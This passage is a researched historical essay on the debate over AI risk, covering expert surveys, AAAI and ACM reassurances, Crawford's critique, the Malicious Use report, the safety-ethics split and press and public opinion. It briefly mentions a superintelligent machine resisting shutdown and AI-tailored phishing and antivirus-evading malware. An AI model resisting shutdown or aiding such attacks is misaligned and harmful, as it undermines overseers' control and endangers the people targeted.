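Two professional societies made a similar case to the American government in July 2016. AAAI, which then had over 3,000 members, told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that successes on narrow problems, such as AlphaGo's, had given people the false impression that machines had general intelligence. It blamed Bostrom's book and prominent people from outside AI for spreading the idea of superintelligence. It asked for better communication with the public and said that "false perceptions of threat" should not lead governments to curtail research.

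The officers of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, complained that journalists featured "celebrity non-experts". They wrote that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. They also set out, more clearly than anyone else, how exaggeration could damage the field:

1. People come to believe that AI is more capable than it is.
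2. They use it, perhaps carelessly, in places where it cannot cope.
3. It disappoints them or does harm.
4. They turn against AI research, and there are fewer innovations.

This is a fair account of the AI winter that followed the 1980s boom. But the first two steps describe overconfidence, and someone who is afraid of AI is unlikely to put it carelessly in charge of anything. The argument applies to warnings only if they convince other people that AI is already very powerful. Some warnings may have had that effect, but the officers gave no example.

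Neither society named a grant or a product that fear of superintelligence had stopped. Two years after the warnings of 2014, the field had plenty of money but too few professors. Engine, a group that represents startups, told the same office that investment in AI startups had grown by more than 400 per cent between 2011 and 2015. AAAI complained that companies were luring academics away with pay that universities could not match.

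AAAI also qualified its reassurance. It pointed out that automated systems can make decisions much faster and in much greater numbers than people can monitor, and called the "arms race" for speed in financial trading dangerous. It suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The 2015 open letter, which journalists had reported as an attempt to rein in AI, had not asked for anything as restrictive.

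Both societies claimed to speak for most researchers, and neither gave a figure. Other people had been trying to count.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

The survey that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* dates from 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing. Bostrom told the Puerto Rico conference that the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Respondents were then asked to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

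They sent the questions to four very different groups:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 35% |
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 19% |
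| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 31% |

More than two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. They had chosen to spend several days discussing general AI or the philosophy of AI, so they were hardly typical. The effect on the predicted dates is modest, since the most-cited authors gave a median only ten years later than the whole group. The effect on estimates of danger is larger. The most-cited authors gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 8 per cent, and the general-AI enthusiasts gave it 24 per cent.

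Müller and Bostrom reported all this, and worried that people who thought the whole idea was confused would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, let them publish his refusal, in which he called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, and three replied. Their answers gave no sign that the majority who had not responded expected later dates, but three replies are too few to be sure.

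The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gave readers outside the field a simpler version. It cited a survey of "the world's top-cited living AI scientists", who strongly expected high-level machine intelligence this century. Surveying the most-cited scientists was sensible, but the group consisted of 29 people.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

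Etzioni suspected that leading researchers were much less worried. In March 2016 AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, people with long records of important work in AI, and 80 answered. The computer scientist Toby Walsh lists Geoffrey Hinton, the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Google's Peter Norvig among them. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never.

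Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, which let him combine the last two answers. The same replies support several headlines:

| Possible headline | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts say superintelligence is more than 25 years away | "More than 25 years" | 67.5% |
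| Nearly all experts say it won't come within 25 years | "More than 25 years" and "never" | 92.5% |
| Three-quarters of experts say it will come | "10–25 years" and "more than 25 years" | 75% |

In their reply, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell proposed a version of the last headline, saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable". That word is slightly too strong, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable. But they were right that Etzioni's headline had even less support, because he had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of their most-cited respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

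Russell was one of the 80 respondents and had answered "more than 25 years". He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, Russell did not believe superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, and neither did Bostrom, who thought his own survey's dates were too early. They asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects were decades away.

Another problem was that each fellow could give only one answer, even though less likely periods also matter. Suppose, for illustration, that all 80 had thought superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years, a 65 per cent chance of arriving later and a 25 per cent chance of never arriving. They would all have chosen "more than 25 years", and the results would have shown nobody expecting it sooner. Karnofsky had made AI his top priority that May because of a 10 per cent chance of transformative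 AI within 20 years, a belief that Etzioni's question could not have detected.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed, and on timing they mostly did. The most-cited researchers in the earlier survey gave a median of 2050 for human-level machines, and only an even chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" too. The surveys differed most clearly in the share who said never. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents did, whereas only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's said there would never be even a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence. This could be because superintelligence is a harder target, or because people like Dreyfus refused to answer the earlier questionnaire.

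Etzioni himself sometimes overstated his results. In his Scientific American interview, he cited them as evidence that human-level AI was at least 25 years away, and said he had asked about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense". He had actually asked about something much smarter than the best human brains, which would presumably come later than human-level AI. He also told Carmichael that many fellows would have chosen "several centuries" if he had offered it, but the survey cannot show how many because it didn't include that option.

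His response, published on 2 November 2016, was short and friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had also emailed Bostrom an apology, which Bostrom had accepted. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said they still differed on many details, but he did not explain how a question about dates could show what the fellows thought about danger.

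Sceptics and those worried about AI risk disagreed about less than the headlines implied. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander observed that sceptics kept making the same two points: that nobody was close to human-level AI, and that it would be foolish to ban AI research. He agreed with both, and wrote that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He also listed established researchers who took the danger seriously, because journalists kept quoting Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and a few others as though they spoke for everyone. One researcher on the list, David McAllester, reported that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, used to tell people who asked that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years.

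### Later surveys

Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a better survey in 2016 and published it in 2017. According to Slate Star Codex, they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. That is only 22 per cent, but the sample did not lean towards people who attended meetings about the distant future. The expected date in this survey moved by 77 years depending on whether the question mentioned tasks or occupations.

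Unlike Etzioni, AI Impacts asked researchers about danger. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the median researcher saw a 5 per cent chance that the overall effect of AI would be extremely bad. Nearly half wanted more safety research than was being done, and 11 per cent thought the field already gave safety too much priority. AAAI had said that most researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's account of superintelligence, which may well have been true, but many of the same people evidently put the chance of disaster at about 5 per cent.

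The researchers' forecasts varied widely, but more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with their typical colleague about when machines would match people. This may help explain why both those warning about AI and those reassuring the public felt entitled to say what "experts" believed.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) provided the most careful evidence for reassurance. Walsh asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts Müller and Bostrom's question about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists, both more than twenty years later than the median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Walsh also asked 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, and their median was 2039,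 close to that of Müller and Bostrom's experts.

Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than people feared, and that researchers should work harder to manage public expectations and so avoid another AI winter. The readers he surveyed may have expected unusually fast progress, since they found the survey through an article about a program that had beaten top poker players. Like Etzioni, Walsh asked about dates and jobs, not about whether people could lose control of the machines.

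For several years the experts' dates hardly changed, and then they moved abruptly. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers the question about tasks that Grace had used in 2016:

| Year of survey | Respondents | What machines can do | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
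| 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Every task better and more cheaply than people | About 2060 |
| 2017 | 200 AI authors | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning researchers | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The median date moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after barely changing in the previous six years. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022, which very likely contributed to the shift. If one year of visible progress can move the median that far, the medians of 2016 and 2017 were a poor basis for telling the public how much time it had. The later date for occupations also moved closer, from 2164 to 2116, but the wording of the question still made a difference of 69 years.

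Opinion about the danger did not become reassuring either. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question, thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Surveys years apart also reach different people each time, so it is hard to tell whether opinions have changed or only the sample has. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses monthly surveys to collect numerical forecasts from computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. Researchers can use the results to see how forecasts change in response to recent events.

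### Whose interests reassurance served

There was an obvious reason to distrust reassurance from people who worked on AI. From the 1950s, tobacco companies encouraged doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and other industries later did the same with pollution and climate change. Companies could often delay regulation without proving their products safe, by persuading officials that scientists had not settled the question. Doubt would be even easier to raise about a harm that nobody has yet observed.

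Academics and companies may each have had an interest in reassuring the public about AI. Academics wanted to protect their field's reputation and grants, and their societies were fairly open about it. AAAI and the ACM group asked the government for more research money in the same submissions in which they played down superintelligence. Companies wanted to avoid regulation. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asked officials to dispel "alarmist myths" that AI would cause mass unemployment or eradicate the human race, and in the same submission opposed any rule requiring companies to reveal their algorithms. The US Chamber of Commerce, in an extract published by MIRI, said that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become sentient, which was not what Bostrom or Russell had argued.

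Even so, by 2018 there was little sign of anything like the tobacco campaign. Companies were not buying advertisements to cast doubt on superintelligence or paying people to attack those who worried about it. Sceptics mostly argued under their own names, and Etzioni apologised for the one notable insult. The boom had also weakened the academic motive, since researchers with several job offers had little reason to fear for their funding. Some of the companies best placed to profit from doubt employed people who shared the worry, and DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of selling their company to Google.

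When someone has a stake in a conclusion, that is a reason to check their argument but not to reject it. Ng's employer stood to lose from strict regulation of AI, but that had no bearing on whether translation software was on the way to human-level intelligence. Critics of MIRI and Bostrom's institute could have dismissed them on the same grounds, because both depended on donors who took existential risk seriously.

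## The case for starting from harms already visible

Some people wanted to start from AI's present problems without reassuring anyone about the technology. Critics of the superintelligence warnings argued that talk of a distant catastrophe drew attention away from discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Others, who wanted to bring the two sides together, took the distant catastrophe more seriously and thought one programme of research and policy could address both concerns.

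### Kate Crawford's criticism

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, made the critics' case in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Warnings from people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, she wrote, but this "hand-wringing" was "a distraction from the very real problems" of existing AI. Her main concern was discrimination. A machine-learning system learns from the data people give it, so one trained mostly on photographs of white people will have more trouble recognising other faces.

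Crawford's most serious example came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had investigated software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. She told New York Times readers that the software was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high-risk, and twice as likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low-risk. The company kept its formulas secret, so nobody outside it could explain why, and judges who saw the scores had little means of understanding them.

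Crawford also objected to who was giving the warnings. In lines that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". She added that the threats had already arrived for people who faced discrimination. Her objection is a reason to distrust the priorities of a small group of similar people, who may overlook harms they seldom suffer, even when they reason in good faith. It doesn't show that superintelligence is safe, and extinction would also kill the people she was defending.

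Crawford and Calo (2016) repeated the charge in *Nature* that October, eight days after the White House published a report on AI. They argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

There was strong evidence that some software discriminated. Calling talk of superintelligence a "distraction" adds the claim that discrimination would have received more money or attention without so much of that talk. The claim is doubtful for money. Musk gave his $10 million because he feared superintelligence, and there is little reason to think he would otherwise have spent it on studying court software. Donors who care most about the distant future tend to weigh AI against nuclear war or climate change rather than biased software.

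It is more plausible that superintelligence competed with short-term concerns for the attention of officials and newspaper readers, and researchers later tested this by experiment. At the White House's AI workshops in 2016, however, many speakers urged officials to concentrate on short-term concerns, so superintelligence was not crowding them out there.

### Bostrom's fear of being swallowed up

By 2015 more AI researchers were taking an interest in ethics, but most of them were thinking about privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. When Khatchadourian asked about this, Bostrom was dismayed and said he feared that such topics would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He then conceded that it might be useful "to build bridges to these different communities" and to make his own issue part of a larger set of things to work on.

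He was already tailoring his message to his audience. At the Royal Society that year he avoided discussing existential risk and told the engineers that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. He still pressed them to think about the danger of building an AI without attending to its ethical design. Afterwards Geoffrey Hinton told him that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people", and that intelligence agencies were already trying to abuse similar technology. Hinton also doubted that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, so at least one leading researcher worried about both misuse and loss of control.

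### Proposals for a shared agenda

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to end the competition. Baum (2016) told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they did not have to choose between short-term and long-term threats, because some actions would address both. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, worked the idea out for an academic journal. He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", and thought they were having the wrong argument. The division that mattered was between people who wanted AI to benefit society and people who pursued it for its intellectual interest. He proposed three kinds of work that presentists and futurists could share:

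- **Social norms.** Make it normal for AI researchers to care about how their work affects society.
- **Technical research.** Work on problems that arise in both present and future systems, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done.
- **Policy.** Bring AI experts into government and set up institutions that will still be useful when the technology changes.

Baum advised stressing near-term AI, since researchers and officials were already interested in it. He expected this to help the long-term cause in two ways. Norms can last for generations, so researchers who had learned to care about the effects of their work would still care when very advanced AI was close. And some researchers who started thinking about ethics would come to care about future generations, as many futurists had.

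He drew a comparison with norms against slavery, racism and sexism. Those cases show that a norm can last, but not that people who adopt it for one purpose will extend it to another. A researcher who spends ten years making lending software fairer may just keep doing that work, which is what Bostrom feared.

Baum ended by rewriting Crawford's opening passage to show how the two sides could be reconciled if both made concessions. Crawford had called talk of superintelligence a distraction. Baum instead gave that role to "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI as a scientific achievement. He mentioned the existential threat last, saying "there may be some chance" of it. He also removed her sentence about sexism and racism, leaving only a general mention of inequality.

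*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, called the divide between the two sets of concerns "a mistake" and argued that each side could benefit from the other's work. It said people worried about the long term should follow present debates, because research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could affect what happens later. People worried about the short term could use the other side's work on forecasting and contingency planning. To bridge the same divide, *Bridging the Gap* (2021) borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on why.

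Such agreements can cover only work that both sides would support anyway. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a disagreement that is arguably a root of the dispute. One side thinks people will eventually be able to build machines they cannot control, and the other thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Both can fund research on making software explain its decisions. But research on stopping a superintelligent machine from resisting shutdown is worth funding only if such a machine might exist, and no choice of words can settle whether it might.

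### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

The most ambitious attempt to start from nearer harms began with a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 on how people might deliberately use AI to do damage. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results a year later. Many of its 26 authors came from the circle of researchers who worried about superintelligence. Miles Brundage worked at Bostrom's institute and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their co-authors included Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, Allan Dafoe and Roman Yampolskiy, and the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work. The group also recruited people from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, from the security company Endgame and from a national security think tank.

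"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its central argument was that AI could remove a trade-off that limits criminals. A fraudulent email sent to a million people will fool very few of them. A message based on one victim's job, friends and hobbies can be far more convincing, but researching and writing it takes skilled work. If software can do that work and is cheap to copy, a criminal can send a million convincing messages. The same reasoning applies to governments that hold data on most of their citizens but cannot afford to have people go through it.

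Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests and persuaded many people to click on a link. Others had trained software to alter malicious programs until antivirus tools missed them. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack by criminals using AI, so their case still relied partly on reasoning. Their argument had fewer steps to defend than Bostrom's, and security researchers had demonstrated several of them in experiments.

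*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the threats with short fictional scenarios. In one, an AI system chooses a brochure to tempt an office manager who likes model trains, and when she opens it, thieves steal the password to her company's security robot. In another, criminals infect hundreds of millions of devices and make tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. A third involves an office-cleaning robot like the one in *Concrete Problems*. An assassin slips it into a German ministry, where it cleans alongside the other robots until it recognises the finance minister and explodes.

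The last story is closest to Crawford's concerns. A man angry about corruption rants online and buys smoke bombs for a protest, and a police officer arrests him because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. "You can't argue with 99.9% accuracy," the officer says, but a system that accurate can still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning violence, and that the system is wrong about one person in every thousand. It will flag 999 of the plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so about ten of every eleven people it flags will have planned no violence.

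Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations:

1. Officials should work closely with technical researchers.
2. Researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to work on, and warn the relevant people when they foresee it.
3. AI developers should borrow methods from fields such as computer security, including "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.
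4. Many more kinds of people should join the discussion.

Like Holden Karnofsky, workshop participants worried about a backlash. They feared that researchers would avoid the subject in case it damaged the field's reputation, cost them funding or led to premature regulation. The first recommendation therefore also included advice to officials not to impede research unless the benefits justified it.

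In their most sensitive proposal, Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers, who usually published everything, often including the code, should sometimes delay or withhold a result. Computer security researchers already did so, keeping serious flaws quiet until someone had repaired them. Brundage and colleagues added that companies should not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real motive was competition.

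### A mild horizon and a loud press release

Brundage and colleagues wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might prove impossible within five years. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, used much stronger language. It described "a clarion call" about a "clear and present danger", beneath a photograph of a military drone. It also extended the period to the coming decade, and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, on what the world could look like in "the next five to ten years".

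Choosing a nearer and more familiar danger did not make the publicity calmer. The BBC and CNET had added drama to the 2015 open letter despite the organisers' efforts to keep it out, but this time a co-author's own university supplied the drama, and journalists followed its tone. Two days after the report was published, SiliconANGLE wrote in *It's true, says new report* (2018) that AI "will go 'Black Mirror' if we're not careful", a reference to the television series about technology going wrong.

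### What the authors left out

Brundage and colleagues narrowed their subject by intention as well as by date. They covered harm that somebody means to do, and this excluded much of what both Crawford and Bostrom cared about:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Crime and terrorism using AI | Yes |
| Surveillance and propaganda by governments | Yes |
| Software that discriminates without anyone intending it | No |
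| Mass unemployment | No |
| Developers neglecting safety in order to win a race | No |
| A very capable system pursuing a badly specified goal | No, apart from a brief mention of accidents |

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* openly left out mass unemployment and a race to neglect safety, while calling them "real, important, and urgent". Leaving out loss of control had advantages. A civil liberties group and a security company could contribute without taking a position on superintelligence. Police forces, software companies and security researchers already existed and could act on the advice. Anyone could also check after five years whether the threats had appeared, which nobody could do with Bostrom's argument.

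The drawback of these scenarios was that they all involved people deliberately misusing AI. Someone who learned about AI risk only from them would conclude that the answer is to protect likely targets and keep powerful systems out of the wrong hands. Those measures would not help if a well-meaning owner lost control of a system. They may even encourage officials to trust a few large developers, which are the most likely to build such a system and to be racing one another.

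Brundage and colleagues returned to much more capable AI in one paragraph of their conclusion. They imagined powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which would do whatever their user or a hacker wanted, so even here the danger comes from a person's goals. They also asked whether describing AI as "dual-use", meaning useful for both good and harm, might work better than stories of a robot apocalypse or effortless prosperity. The term describes misuse well but doesn't cover disasters that nobody intended.

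### How safety and ethics researchers grew apart

By this time the two concerns belonged to separate research communities. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to the fear of extinction and research on fair machine learning to the fear of inequity. Safety researchers forecast what AI might do and used ideas from economic game theory to align a machine's objective with what people want. They had no conference of their own, but held workshops at the large AI conferences and attracted philanthropic money. Fairness researchers drew on law and the social sciences, and investigations such as ProPublica's encouraged them. Their workshop grew into a conference, now called FAccT.

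Shazeda Ahmed, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several colleagues studied the AI safety community as outsiders. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members connect through online forums and career advice, and produce forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take a job at an AI company and keep reading the same forums. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits this culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking.

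Open Philanthropy had set out to create much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe. The same network could spread mistaken assumptions as efficiently as sound ones, creating a larger version of the echo chamber that worried Karnofsky. But Ahmed and colleagues did not examine the ethics community in the same depth, so their study cannot show whether people in that community were any less inclined to listen mainly to one another.

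Safety researchers have replied that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. They also reject the charge that companies invented the danger to advertise their products. The Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute were both at least ten years older than OpenAI, which supports the researchers on this point, though a company can still profit from a fear it did not invent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* takes a middle position, arguing that these researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

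Philosophers have questioned the boundary between AI safety and research on harms already visible. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI is safety research. By that definition, Crawford was working on AI safety in 2016. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, called for a clearer account of research priorities, which they thought would help people find neglected areas.

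The split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers persisted. Researchers working on existing harms criticised the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, because they thought it focused on speculative risks. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

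In their data, however, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used terms from both fields. Keywords are a crude guide to belief, since a researcher can write about "fairness" and "robustness" without sharing Crawford's concern about defendants or Bostrom's about machines. But the figure suggests that more people worked on both subjects than the public quarrel implied.

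## What the press printed and the public took away

People arguing about AI risk made confident claims about newspapers and their readers. Oren Etzioni and the professional societies complained that the press exaggerated the danger, and Kate Crawford complained that talk of superintelligence distracted people from discrimination. They mostly argued from examples, such as the headlines about the 2015 open letter. Other researchers have since counted articles, polled the public and run experiments.

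### How often newspapers sounded alarmed

In 2009 The New York Times turned Eric Horvitz's sceptical AAAI panel into a story about worried scientists. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) measured how typical that story was. They searched more than three million articles that the newspaper had published since 1986 and kept about 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic about AI and marked any specific hopes or concerns it expressed.

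Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Coverage of AI grew steeply from late 2009, with more articles of both kinds.

The share of AI articles mentioning fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples of this growing fear is the 2009 article about Horvitz's own panel. The fear was still rare, with 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than three per hundred paragraphs. That may be too many, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern even if only one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the concern.

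Coverage in other American newspapers was less positive. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. About 53 per cent mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48 per cent at least one risk. Business was the main topic of about 35 per cent, and "threat" of 8.5 per cent (34 articles). More than half the articles came from The New York Times, so the study is only partly an independent check on the earlier result.

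Chuan and colleagues also rated how specific the articles were. Articles about misuse, lost jobs or privacy tended to be more detailed than articles about any benefit. Articles about runaway machines and threats to human existence were vaguer.

In Britain, companies shaped much of the news coverage of AI. Brennen and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. This was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government. Journalists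 seldom questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem.

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the researchers' complaint. They coined the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, especially pictures of the film's killer robot, was to blame for public concern about AI. They used Google software to score the emotional tone of news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

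Sentiment-analysis software is crude. A report that machines will soon be brilliant at everything may score as positive, though some readers would find it frightening. Fast and Horvitz used human readers partly because ordinary sentiment analysis does not distinguish optimism from pessimism. Their readers also found more hope than fear, so that conclusion does not depend on the software.

*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a smaller University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news network, also found that most stories were positive, although a "Pandora's box" account of runaway science was one of the two most common ways of presenting AI. Coverage of AI in health was the most positive. Of the 90 articles examined in *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, 78 were hopeful and four were negative.

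### Why researchers saw it differently

Alarm did not dominate coverage of AI up to 2018, but the researchers who complained about it were describing a real problem. Few articles about AI discussed superintelligence, but a researcher whom a journalist phoned about the open letter was quite likely to appear in one that did. Content studies also give a paragraph deep in the business section the same weight as a front-page warning from Stephen Hawking, although far more people would read and remember the warning.

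The complaint about "celebrity non-experts" holds up better. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the British articles, about twice the share that relied on government sources. Some of those articles may have been about his cars, but one person would be unlikely to appear that often if specialists were leading the debate.

The ACM officers had also feared that people would overestimate what AI could do. The British study suggests that newspapers encouraged this, mainly by repeating what companies told them about their products. Warnings about superintelligence may have contributed, but there were far fewer of them. Researchers who wanted to prevent another AI winter had at least as much reason to complain about press releases as about those warnings.

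Coverage seems to have become more negative since. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of global news in which most headlines about AI were neutral, but more were negative than positive. The comparison with the earlier studies is only rough, because headlines are often harsher than their articles.

### What the public thought

People can be worried about AI even when newspaper coverage of it is cheerful. In a 2015 British Science Association poll cited by Fast and Horvitz, one in three people thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. Fast and Horvitz wrote that polls showed "increasing existential fear", but they also noted that nobody had repeated those polls over time, and a poll taken only once cannot show an increase.

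Americans were uneasy too, often about the economic effects of automation. In a 2017 Pew survey that Chuan and colleagues cite, more people were worried than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs, and 76 per cent feared that robots and AI would increase inequality.

The most detailed American survey of the period asked about the distant future as well. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, asked people to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day and to say how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run. ECN's *How do Americans feel about impending AI apocalypse* (2019) gives the answers:

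| Expected effect on humanity | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 34% |
| Of these, "extremely bad", possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Good | 27% |
| Not much effect either way | 21% |
| Don't know | 18% |

The 12 per cent is a share of people, so it cannot be compared with the 5 per cent probability that the median researcher gave in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

Some Americans who expected harm from high-level machine intelligence did not oppose developing it. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, the Oxford group that ran the survey, 31 per cent supported development and 27 per cent opposed it. Since 34 per cent expected harm, at least 7 per cent expected harm without opposing development. Support was higher among people with household incomes above $100,000 (47 per cent) than among those below $30,000 (24 per cent), and higher among men than women.

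The surveys also give some support to those who disliked talk of demons and evil robots. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021), a review of surveys from around the world, found that the public tended to think of AI as similar to a person, while AI researchers did not. Someone who imagines a machine with human motives will look for malice and may miss the danger of a badly specified goal. Science fiction encouraged people to think this way long before Musk, so the surveys cannot show how much the warnings contributed.

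More recent polls find that many people worry about AI but don't see it as an urgent problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The survey was carried out by the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of the paper's authors. Only 31 per cent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Around 60 per cent were concerned about losing control of it, a figure that had held steady across various polls. But when people ranked the world's problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

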